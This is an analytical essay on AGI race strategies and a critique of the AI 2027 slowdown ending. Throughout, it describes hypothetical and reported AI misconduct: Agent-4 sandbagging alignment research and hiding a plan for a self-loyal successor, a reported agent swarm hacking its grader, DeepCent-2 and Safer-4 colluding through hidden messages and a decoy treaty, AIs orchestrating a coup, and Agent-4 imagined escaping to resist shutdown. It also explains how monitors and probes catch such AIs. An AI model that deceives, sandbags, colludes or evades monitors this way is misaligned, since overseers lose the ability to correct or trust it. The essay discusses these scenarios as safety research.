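Max Tegmark, who invented the Omegas, replied to Amodei in the same month. In *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls the entente "fundamentally flawed" whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and says it harms American security. His main reason is that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race, because both sides lose as soon as either builds an AGI that nobody can control.

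The objection applies to both parts of the strategy. An army of AIs gives the coalition no military superiority if the AIs don't obey it, and the coalition can't keep a promise to China to share benefits that it doesn't control, even if China believes the promise. Tegmark prefers that the United States and China each impose safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and build only AI tools that people can control.

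Aschenbrenner (2024) had already conceded much of this, calling the reliable control of AI much smarter than humans "an unsolved technical problem", though one that researchers can solve. He wants a two-year lead because he thinks things could easily go wrong during a fast intelligence explosion and that failure could be catastrophic. He and Tegmark agree that no reliable method exists yet, but they disagree about whether a project in a race could find one in time and would stop if it didn't.

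Amodei had conceded the point in another way, by setting it aside in his 2024 essay, which he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* as the dream of a civilization "where the risks had been addressed". On this reading, the entente is a plan for using AI that is already safe. But Amodei also urged democracies to scale up quickly, which they would have to do before anyone knew whether the AI was safe. Tegmark's argument applies mostly to that earlier stage. It shows that the coalition would be betting on a solution it doesn't have, not that control is impossible.

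Tegmark later described a camp within AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically say that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better if their own side builds it.

### What Amodei changed in 2026

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and a government agency with the power to block dangerous ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), from September, goes further and says that developers must improve their models more slowly.

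He gave two reasons. The first, he says, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

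His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what others do. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, for which they would need government support. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

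Much of the 2024 position survives:

| | Amodei in 2024 | Amodei in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should lead | Democracies | Democracies, because a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" |
| Chips | Keep them from adversaries | Keep the export controls, tighten security and stop rivals from copying models |
| Pace | Scale up quickly | Slow the growth of capabilities without halting training |
| Authoritarian states | Isolate them until they take the bargain | Try to coordinate with them and verify compliance |
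| Loss of control | Supposes that people have dealt with it | A main reason to slow down |

In 2024 Amodei wanted the lead mainly as leverage over other countries. The biggest change in 2026 is that he also wants to use it to buy time, as Aschenbrenner had proposed. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up the American lead. But according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

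His third step is closer to a treaty signed during the race than to a winner's settlement, since each side would restrain itself and check the other. But he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, took this remark as evidence that Amodei was promoting an AI cold war.

It is hard for the leader to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. A column in The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up, and the column says Amodei's plan would lead there. According to the column, the model shows that the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its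 chip supply doesn't have the same effect. That would be a reason to tell Beijing much more about incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Export controls could still protect the lead in the meantime, as long as they don't convince China that the talk of safety is a trick.

A speed limit on AI that improves itself would also be hard to verify. Amodei models the limit on SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data center where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. Amodei includes such a speed limit among the principles for legislation in a follow-up essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei still asserts, without much argument,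 that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### What China would do with the offer

Both proposals need aligned AI. Aschenbrenner hopes to finish solving alignment during the race, and Amodei's 2024 essay assumes a world that has already dealt with the risks. Aschenbrenner suggests that a comfortable lead would be two years, although he thinks a lead of only months could be militarily decisive. Amodei asked in 2024 only for a clear advantage, even a temporary one. Both expect the rival to weigh the costs and accept a good offer once it can no longer win. Aschenbrenner pays more attention to how China could avoid that position by building faster, stealing the model or attacking.

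Neither account describes how a Chinese government would decide whether to accept the terms. It would first have to believe that it had lost. Aschenbrenner wants the American project locked down so tightly that China can't find out what the project has built, but China can't judge how far behind it is without some of that information. The Americans could demonstrate what their AI can do, but a demonstration strong enough to convince Beijing would probably also frighten it, and might push it to attack while it still could.

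Chinese leaders might also accept the offer publicly and continue in secret. Aschenbrenner expects a strong temptation to do this under any early treaty. His later settlement leaves enforcement to the winner, but he doesn't describe how inspectors would get into Chinese data centers or what would happen if the government turned them away. It is also unclear what the entente would do if its most powerful adversary preferred to remain isolated.

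If China expected to lose the race, it could threaten Taiwan's chip factories without attacking any American data centers. The United States would then have to decide how much of its lead to fight for. Aschenbrenner noticed that people who expected AGI around 2027 and people who worried about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan were naming roughly the same year. He compares Taiwan to Berlin in 1960, had most of the world's uranium been there.

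The reaction to *We Must Pace the Frontier* is some evidence of how China might receive such an offer, though Amodei was asking for less than either 2024 plan. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and "militarily existential". He suggested talking about dangers that both sides recognize. Newspapers can easily be hostile, and a government facing defeat might well be more flexible than its press. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and neither 2024 plan gives a detailed answer.

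## The AI 2027 slowdown ending

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei explained in detail how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China's leaders never get the chance to react, because their AI secretly makes a deal with the American one. The events that produce the deal take nine months, and for part of that time the United States has no lead.

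By September 2027, OpenBrain leaves nearly all its research to an AI called Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its main foreign rival is DeepCent, a company around which Beijing has gathered China's best AI researchers. China stole an earlier OpenBrain model in February, and DeepCent is now two months behind.

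### The vote to slow down

Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at hard tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answers, so Agent-4 learned to look honest. It secretly plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the Spec, OpenBrain's written statement of the goals and rules its AIs should follow.

The safety team has two main clues. Adding random noise to a model usually makes it worse, but copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research when the team does this, as if they had been deliberately doing it badly. The team also uses probes, crude detectors for particular kinds of thought, and finds Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. In the footnotes, co-authors Kokotajlo and Lifland call it very plausible that nobody would catch such an AI. The AI Futures Project treats the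 discovery and shutdown of Agent-4 as a key difference between this ending and its 2026 scenario.

In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The White House responds to the outcry by setting up the same Oversight Committee as in Kastner's scenario. The worried researchers want the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would lose the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the scenario's other ending, two members vote the other way and the committee decides 6–4 to carry on.

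OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so that half a million of them have to message each other in English, which weaker AIs can read. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment experts, making the alignment team about five times as large. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and question each one separately about its earlier research. All the versions claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict each other on the details because they can't agree on a story. The experts work out that Agent-4 has mostly learned how to read the inner workings of AIs like itself. It hid this so that it could use the method to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

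The replacement, Safer-1, is weaker than Agent-4, but people can read its thoughts because it has to think in English. Agent-4 does much of its thinking in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read but that may carry over a thousand times more information than words. OpenBrain doesn't train Safer-1 to make its thoughts look nice, since that could teach it to hide the bad ones. Other software rewords the thoughts to make coded messages difficult, and for large tasks separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but it can't plot much without its overseers seeing the plot in its thoughts.

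The change slows OpenBrain considerably. Agent-4 has an AI R&D progress multiplier of 70, while Safer-1 has only just reached 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train its replacement, Safer-1, because research has become too fast for unassisted humans. OpenBrain suspects Agent-4 of sabotage but trusts its own monitoring to prevent any harm.

### Losing the lead and buying more compute

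OpenBrain has spent October training a weaker model than the one it already had, while DeepCent has continued its own development. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defense. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70%, but the American compute that OpenBrain doesn't get is in small clusters, is used for essential work or would be too hard to secure.

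The plan works only because the competitors cooperate. Their leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments in return for places in the merged project. Without that cooperation, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect "a huge political and legal nightmare".

The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some of them fantasize about taking over the world, as the CEO in Kastner's scenario does. Nobody tries, partly because an AI that thinks in English can't easily hide a secret loyalty. Changes to the Spec need the whole committee's approval. Members can also read the logs of one another's conversations with the AIs, so none can get superhuman help plotting against the rest.

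By December, China's AIs have roughly caught up with America's. But American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25%, partly because it has to keep testing its data for sabotage, and OpenBrain has five times its compute. AIs now do all the research in both countries, so China can't hope that a few brilliant people will make up the difference. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if that doesn't happen.

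Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Any of these would need verification, and *AI 2027* describes four methods:

- Spies and satellites could look for large training runs, though they might miss a well-hidden one.
- Inspectors could check that chips are switched off. This is simple and reliable but extremely expensive. A hidden cluster with 5% of the old compute could still do research at about 5% of the old speed, so over time a pause would favor the country that is better at hiding chips.
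- Tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips could report what the chips are doing. Each country would help design the devices and supervise their installation in the other's data centers.
- Lie detectors built by advanced AI could test whether officials are cheating, but politicians don't want lie detectors that work.

The AIs expect the monitoring devices to work if both governments cooperate. But neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the devices can stop the other side from cheating, so they reach no agreement. The United States tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry location trackers. Seven months later, both governments accept a treaty that depends on similar monitoring, because their AIs recommend it.

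OpenBrain's alignment work succeeds in January 2028. Hundreds of researchers try many training methods on Safer-1's design and read the resulting AIs' thoughts to see which goals each method produced. They arrive at Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October 2027. Humans can't understand Safer-3's more powerful design, but Safer-2 can, and it helps them check Safer-3. OpenBrain plans to keep using each trusted AI to oversee the next.

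DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem, but it would fall further behind if it slowed down. It chooses an alignment method that reduces performance only slightly and that everyone present thinks will probably work. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that alignment is such a young field that almost any method has at least one expert who will call it safe.

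### "We win, they lose"

In February 2028, Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent-1. American sabotage now slows China's progress by 40%, including the time China loses by strengthening its own defenses. DeepCent's data centers are hard to hack, so the attackers concentrate on its chip supply, its electricity and the few humans involved.

At these speeds, a month of work yields as much algorithmic progress as 200 months of human research for OpenBrain and 150 months for DeepCent. The gap therefore grows every month by

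200 − 150 = 50 months

or a little over four years. If nothing changed between February and the deal in July, OpenBrain would gain 250 months, almost 21 years.

This overstates the lead because the multiplier counts only better algorithms, which have historically produced about half of AI progress. The other half came from more compute, which AI researchers can't speed up in the same way. Averaging the two halves gives OpenBrain an overall speed of (200 + 1)/2, or about 100 times normal, and DeepCent about 75 times, so the gap grows by 25 months a month. Diminishing returns would shrink the gap much more. In the earlier example of a field with five to ten years of improvements left, OpenBrain would exhaust those improvements in 9 to 18 days and DeepCent in 12 to 24, so DeepCent would catch up three to six days after OpenBrain finished.

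The lead could be larger for two reasons. Each multiplier compares a company with its own speed without AI, and DeepCent would start out slower than OpenBrain because it has fewer chips for experiments. It is also unclear whether DeepCent's multiplier of 150 already includes the sabotage. If it doesn't, the multiplier falls to 90, and the gap in algorithms grows by 110 months every month. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the multipliers "highly uncertain estimates". But the Chinese AI is still worth bargaining with in July, so the scenario doesn't depict it as decades behind.

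The President asks Safer-3 what to do, and it describes three strategies. The United States could keep its AI contained and let China overtake it. It could race as hard as possible until it can defeat China militarily or destroy it from within, though China might go to war first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Or the two countries could make a deal that gives each of them most of what it wants. According to a footnote, Safer-3 isn't certain that humans will keep control of its successors, and it thinks it could reduce that risk if a deal gave it time to be careful.

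The President chooses to race, under a slogan from the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen, "We win, they lose". He reasons that China may not go to war and that, if it does, he can probably make a deal before the war becomes nuclear. Both countries then set up special economic zones where AIs can build factories and robots without the usual regulations, and many of the new machines are weapons. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts converting car factories and expects to make a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

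The superintelligent Safer-4 follows in April. The alignment team can't tell whether it is aligned, because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the safety argument. Some researchers beg for more time but don't get it, since DeepCent is close behind.

At a summit in June, the Americans warn that DeepCent-2, the latest Chinese model, is probably only pretending to be aligned. They offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model, but China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then propose tests that China can run in its own data centers. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. But it is in charge of security at the data centers and could have tampered with the results. Lie detectors wouldn't settle the matter either. China wouldn't trust an American one, and DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged a Chinese one so that honest Americans appeared to be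 lying.

### The deal of July 2028

While the negotiations continue, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 in a way it can easily deny, for example by putting hints in its public writing that Safer-4 understands but humans don't. If Safer-4 reported the hints, the Chinese Communist Party wouldn't believe an American AI.

DeepCent-2 admits that it is completely misaligned. It doesn't care about China and sees the Chinese population as an annoyance. It wants to accumulate power, compute and certain kinds of information forever, doing research and gradually taking resources from the stars. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training succeeded and that it will one day help the Americans and their allies settle the universe.

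The two AIs divide space according to their power. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and lets Safer-4 do more or less what it wants there. For an extra few percent of resources, it also agrees that Safer-4 may replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state. *AI 2027* doesn't give the percentages, but a footnote explains that the AIs reach them by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a traditional negotiation.

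Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce the bargain. They plan to design a new AI together, called Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to enforce their treaty regardless of later orders or attempts to retrain it. The two AIs will also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. China and the United States will replace their old chips and AIs with the new ones and use standard international monitoring to check on each other.

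The governments have to agree to all this work, so the AIs also write a decoy treaty for the public. It promises peace and gives both countries practically everything they want, and Consensus-1 will supposedly enforce it. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, so the American government knows that China's AI is deceiving its own government. Both governments accept, and the public in both countries is delighted. The President appears to have made the compromise that Safer-3 suggested in February, but he has secretly secured the victory he chose instead.

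Consensus-1 restricts the United States too. A later president who wanted to take back DeepCent-2's share of space couldn't order or retrain Consensus-1 to allow it.

The two AIs don't need to find every old chip, because a country that broke the treaty would have to fight both the other country and the part of its own infrastructure that already ran Consensus-1. In the scenario's other ending, the AI Futures Project gives the example of a side that cheats when the replacement is 30% complete and must fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its opponent's. If both countries had 100 chips and strength depended only on the number of chips, the cheater would have 70 chips against 130.

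Replacing 30% of the chips might not be enough if the countries are unequal. Suppose the United States has 500 chips and China has 100, the same ratio as between OpenBrain and DeepCent. If the United States cheated at that point, it would have 350 chips against 250 and might well win. At 40%, each side would have 300. Once two thirds of the chips were new, the United States would have about 167 against 433. Replacing a supermajority of the chips would therefore deter even the stronger country. This is only a rough model, since a few chips in the right place could matter more than thousands elsewhere. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the two sides can replace the most important chips first, which would deter cheating fairly early.

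Hidden data centers matter less than they would have in December, because Consensus-1 has to search for and expose them once it runs on most of a country's chips. Both sides also upgrade gradually and on the same schedule, so neither would gain by backing out at any point.

### The coup of 2030 and who rules afterwards

The chip factories start converting in August 2028, and by October a significant minority of the world's chips are new. The peace treaty helps the American Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, win the November election easily. Over the next year or so, robots become common, cures for many diseases arrive, and poverty disappears even in developing countries.

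Around 2030, surprisingly large protests for democracy break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. The protests turn into a bloodless coup with help from drones, and elections follow. The AIs in both countries have been planning the government's overthrow for years, under an agreement enforced through the new chips that the government had adopted.

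Similar events happen in other countries, and most remaining international conflicts die down or end in America's favor. Countries join a highly federal world government that uses the United Nations name but is obviously under American control. People begin to settle the solar system.

It is less obvious who controls the United States. The Oversight Committee has commanded the AIs since 2027, although it allowed a mostly fair election in 2028 and gave both parties equal access to AI advice. *AI 2027* argues that this arrangement can't last, because people would eventually realize how much power the committee has and demand that it return this power to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to comply or use its AIs to end democracy.

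Kokotajlo and colleagues find it plausible that the committee would give up its power and also plausible that it would keep it. If the committee is divided, members who favor democracy could alert Congress, and control of the AIs might pass to Congress and eventually to the public. But some members may be ambitious, and others may fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes. The members would also have the easiest route to power in history, since the AI that arranged a bloodless coup in China could presumably arrange one in the United States. The committee could also hide the extent of its power from the public by restricting access to honest AI.

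Safer-4 could have predicted all this, so the decisive struggle inside the committee probably takes place by the end of 2028, out of public view. The AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario calls the final stage an "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" and says that the committee, thankfully, uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. The settlement therefore depends on the restraint of ten to twenty people, even after the settlement has removed every foreign rival.

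### What the team said about its own ending

*AI 2027* includes several warnings that neither ending is a recommendation. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed to predict what would happen, and they disagree with many of the choices people make in both endings, though they think slowing down in October 2027 is better than racing on. In a footnote about the scenario as a whole, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they hope it "does not come to pass". The warnings matter because the scenario reached people in power, including Vice President JD Vance, who read it, according to Axios.

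The team found the slowdown ending harder to write than the race ending. They explain in a footnote that they were trying to reach a good outcome "starting from a rather difficult situation", and that they went through several versions. The scenario deliberately makes the situation bad at the branching point, where OpenBrain already depends on a misaligned AI that is better at AI research than any human, China is two months behind, and the governments have no treaty. The team also stressed that, from October 2027 onwards, they were guessing the strategies of AIs more capable than the best humans at most things, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

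In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the scenario but found "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in this ending. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team's later *AI 2040: Plan A*, by contrast, is a recommendation and not a prediction.

In 2025, the AI 2027 team thought that several AI companies, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seemed to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and asked them to publish their own scenarios. In a footnote, the team added that most of these companies were arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending, because they believed their AIs would be aligned from the start. It got this impression from private conversations with company employees, most of whom didn't expect to need a slowdown.

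### Changing one fact at a time

Some of the ending's details could change without much effect, such as the coup coming in 2032 or the robots taking twice as long to build. Other details determine who wins or whether there is a settlement at all.

If DeepCent had as much compute as OpenBrain, the slowdown would set OpenBrain back far more relative to its rival. Each month that OpenBrain works at a multiplier of 20 instead of 70, it gives up 50 months of human-pace progress in algorithms. In the story, its fivefold advantage in compute lets it win back the lead by February. With equal compute, DeepCent would probably stay ahead, because it spends so little time on alignment. American sabotage would also be weaker, since it depends on hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which need chips to run. The committee would know this before it voted, and two members might well change their minds.

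The deal would also be different. If the AIs still divided space according to their power, DeepCent-2 would get about half, or more if it were ahead. It might leave Earth to Safer-4, since it cares so little about it. But if DeepCent-2 were far ahead, it would have little reason to offer a deal.

OpenBrain's advantage in compute isn't very secure even in the story. Without the forced sales in November, it would have had only twice as much compute as DeepCent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, and Chinese hawks have been urging action against Taiwan since August 2027. A blockade of Taiwan could stop the supply of new chips, including the replacements the treaty requires, though OpenBrain would keep the chips it already had.

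If the compute stayed unequal but Safer-4 were misaligned, people might see almost no difference. Safer-4 would still pass the tests, and it could still bargain with DeepCent-2, propose a peace treaty and report good news to the White House in July 2028. The report would be false, but the president couldn't tell. Something very similar happens in the race ending, where a misaligned American AI called Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree to support each other against the humans. They also create a Consensus-1, which replaces them both, serves their interests and eventually kills humanity with biological weapons.

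The outcome therefore depends on the alignment work between October 2027 and April 2028. The English thoughts of Safer-1 and its successor must reveal their real goals, the new training method must produce the right ones, and Safer-2 and Safer-3 must each judge the next model correctly. This is conceivable because AIs do most of the work and complete years of research each month. But a mistake at any stage could pass to all later models, and by then only AIs could find it. The team's 2026 proposal is much more cautious and, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, includes a decade spent solving alignment.

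Suppose finally that Safer-4 is aligned but DeepCent-2 is loyal to Beijing. DeepCent-2 would not make a secret offer, and it would report any secret approach from Safer-4. The coup of 2030 would probably fail, because it needs China's own AI systems to sabotage the police. The United States would have to negotiate with or fight a Chinese government that had its own superintelligent adviser.

A genuine treaty would be possible. Consensus-1 could enforce one as well as it enforces the secret deal, and it might even solve the commitment problem by stopping the United States from breaking its promises once the country was strong enough to do so. But the terms would be quite different, because China's leaders would surely insist on staying in power and would want China to receive the country's share of space. The President might refuse, as he had already refused a compromise in February while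 his lead was growing. China was making vague threats of war even then, and a loyal DeepCent-2 could tell China's leaders how little time they had left to carry them out.

The United States gets a favorable deal in this ending because the Chinese AI is misaligned, although the AI Futures Project's summary presents that AI as the main obstacle to a good outcome. DeepCent-2 can betray the Chinese government for a few percent of the resources in space because it loses nothing it values. Safer-4 reaches its settlement with DeepCent-2, and the Chinese government agrees only to the decoy. The ending shows how a race winner might bribe a misaligned AI, but it gives almost no evidence about what a government in control of its own AI would accept.

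## How critics judged the AI 2027 ending, and how rewritten versions change it

Most critics of *AI 2027* have argued about its dates. Max Harms of MIRI and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also asked whether its endings would follow if superhuman AI arrived that fast. Harms thinks the slowdown ending is far too hopeful and calls the race ending the only realistic one. Buterin, by contrast, thinks the scenario makes the leading AI absurdly powerful while leaving everyone else's defenses about where they were. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts Buterin's essay and answers it passage by passage, and other researchers joined the discussion.

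### Whether a few months are enough to align the AI

The slowdown is short partly because the team couldn't write a convincing longer one. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said they spent a while trying to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but every version needed governments to behave in ways that seemed unrealistic. Lifland thinks all his co-authors would agree that the people in the published ending can't be very confident that their AI is aligned, even though it turns out to be.

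The team had numerical forecasts for compute and the speed of AI progress, but nothing comparable for alignment. Lifland says they worked out at a whiteboard what the AI would want at each point in the story. They made the AI misaligned mostly because that was already the team's median view. He has since tried a very simple model in which the chance of alignment depends on how much compute a company devotes to it and how good its leaders' decisions are. He doubts that such a model will be very useful until someone can estimate how much each safety measure narrows an AI's possible goals.

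Harms approves of making Safer-1 think in English and of not training it to have nice-looking thoughts. But OpenBrain's researchers then try many training methods and look for the ones whose AIs seem safe, which he says still selects for AIs that look safe.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose OpenBrain tries 100 training methods, and five of them produce an aligned AI. Reading the AIs' thoughts clears those five and exposes 90% of the other 95, so on average 9.5 misaligned AIs also pass. The chance that an AI that passes is aligned is then

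5 / (5 + 9.5) ≈ 34%

If the test exposed 99% of the misaligned AIs, the chance would be 84%. Trying more methods of the same quality wouldn't help, because the numbers of aligned and misaligned AIs that pass would grow in the same proportion. The researchers would have to improve the test or find out why some methods work, and by 2028 they need AIs' help to do either.

The researcher Tom Davidson, discussing defensive technology with Kokotajlo, suggested a way to check whether those AIs were holding back. The company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising ideas and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that employees wouldn't agree on what the missing idea meant. He said outside experts could probably name ten things OpenAI should do to avoid concentrating power, but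 when the company doesn't do them, hardly anyone concludes that it is evil.

Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought this comparison made OpenBrain look too weak. He argued that if the whole company demanded the work, it would have about as much influence over its AI as the government and most of civil society combined would have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this was true of a company that distrusts its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trust it. The slowdown ending contains both situations. In late 2027 OpenBrain has just caught Agent-4 lying and checks everything. By April 2028 its leaders are in a hurry again and overrule the researchers who want more time to test Safer-4.

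Harms doubts that the politicians would take the problem seriously even in 2027. He expects Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to think like people who are used to managing other people, and to ask for better oversight when they need a different kind of mind. He holds this view loosely, since someone like Elon Musk or Sam Altman might persuade them otherwise. But he expects every warning sign to be ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore it. In the story, OpenBrain's slowdown is decided by a single 6–4 vote, so slightly less concern among those voting could produce the other ending.

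Harms also thinks that Agent-4 gives up much too easily. *AI 2027* is on the internet, so Agent-4 would have read it and would know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to escape from its data centers beforehand and prepare to retaliate if it is shut down. It might also campaign for legal personhood, and he can imagine India, Russia or Saudi Arabia offering it a home in return for its help.

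### Whether one company would stay in front

In 2025, Harms objected to the scenario's assumption that the front-runner would be more than three months ahead of everyone else. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already close together, and he expected them to stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal secrets. He also thought China might match or overtake the American companies by August 2027, because it would have combined its projects while the American companies were still competing with each other.

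Lifland now agrees about the American companies. He told AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, so they assumed it would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing that assumption would have meant rewriting most of the scenario. He thinks they could have foreseen the closer race. OpenAI was ahead mainly because it had started using much more compute before the others, and compute was spreading to more companies.

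He thinks a closer race has mixed effects. The companies distrust each other, which gives each another reason not to slow down. But they also have to release their best models sooner, which lets the public see what AI can do, and no single company controls all the powerful AIs. This last benefit could disappear if the government favored one company, which could then probably crush its competitors even if their AIs were almost as good.

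How much a one-month lead is worth depends on whether AI research keeps accelerating. Lifland describes a newer model from the team that gives a condition for this. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the total stock of research behind it. Each tenfold gain in S requires R to grow by β factors of ten. It also makes the AIs better at choosing and interpreting experiments, which speeds up research by M factors of ten. With a fixed amount of compute and suitable units, S = R^(1/β), and research accumulates at the rate

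dR/dt = S^M = R^(M/β)

If M is greater than β, progress is faster than exponential, and two companies one month apart on the same curve move further apart in capability. If M equals β, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor. If M is less than β, that factor shrinks toward one, and the one-month lead eventually hardly matters. The team estimates β from past progress, and M partly by asking people how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the average ones. Lifland says a lot of uncertainty remains. The equation leaves out leaks and theft, which are the reasons Harms expects the gap to stay small.

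Buterin's objection would apply even if one company did stay far ahead. *AI 2027* has cures for cancer and aging by 2029, he points out, so the rest of the world should have much better defenses by then too. He discusses the race ending, in which the AIs kill nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of four, tests that detect an infection within hours by three, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of

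4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A virus that each carrier would have passed to 15 people would then reach fewer than one on average and die out. He expects something similar in computer security, where developers could use AI to find the bugs in their software before attackers do. Officials facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could consult a slightly weaker one that is on their side. He doesn't claim that people would win a war against a superintelligence, only that an AI already in a powerful position might decide not to attack if the attack would probably go at least partly wrong.

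The coup in the slowdown ending also depends on weak defenses, since China can't stop protesters and drones backed by AI. But DeepCent-2 helped build those defenses and is on the attackers' side. Kokotajlo replies similarly to Buterin about the race ending, arguing that by 2028 the leading companies have merged with their competitors, bought them or driven them out of business, so nobody else is left to build good defenses. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, he argues, it would still have to defeat a robot army made in the world's two largest economies.

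Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI, but he expects that aligning its AI would put a company more than three months behind. Davidson thought even a six-month delay would be acceptable, because factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. He took Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge the American projects, whereas the President merges them in the slowdown ending.

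Buterin objected mainly that the AI 2027 ending leaves humanity's survival dependent on one superintelligence staying aligned. He didn't see how people could ever get out of that position. Kokotajlo agreed that a single dominant AI shouldn't be the only plan, and said he wanted international coordination on AGI development.

### What Beijing would have to accept

The American victory depends on three choices by China's leaders. They let DeepCent-2 guard the data centers where they are testing it, they keep American experts away from it, and they accept new chips that run only an AI DeepCent-2 helped to design.

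Buterin thinks governments can still choose between letting one supplier run all their security and giving local authorities control, with a mixture of local and open-source technology. Kokotajlo replied that the United States wouldn't choose local control, though it is safer, because it would lose time against China, it would already have decided that its AIs were trustworthy, and those AIs would be very good at lobbying. The time pressure and the lobbying would affect Beijing just as much. But China's leaders have less reason to trust their AI, because they know that Agent-4 was misaligned and DeepCent suspects that its own model is too.

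Finnveden expects governments to want AIs from several companies in their armed forces, which might make a coup harder, but he adds that the AIs could conspire with each other if all of them were misaligned. In *AI 2027*, China doesn't have this option because it has put its best researchers into DeepCent.

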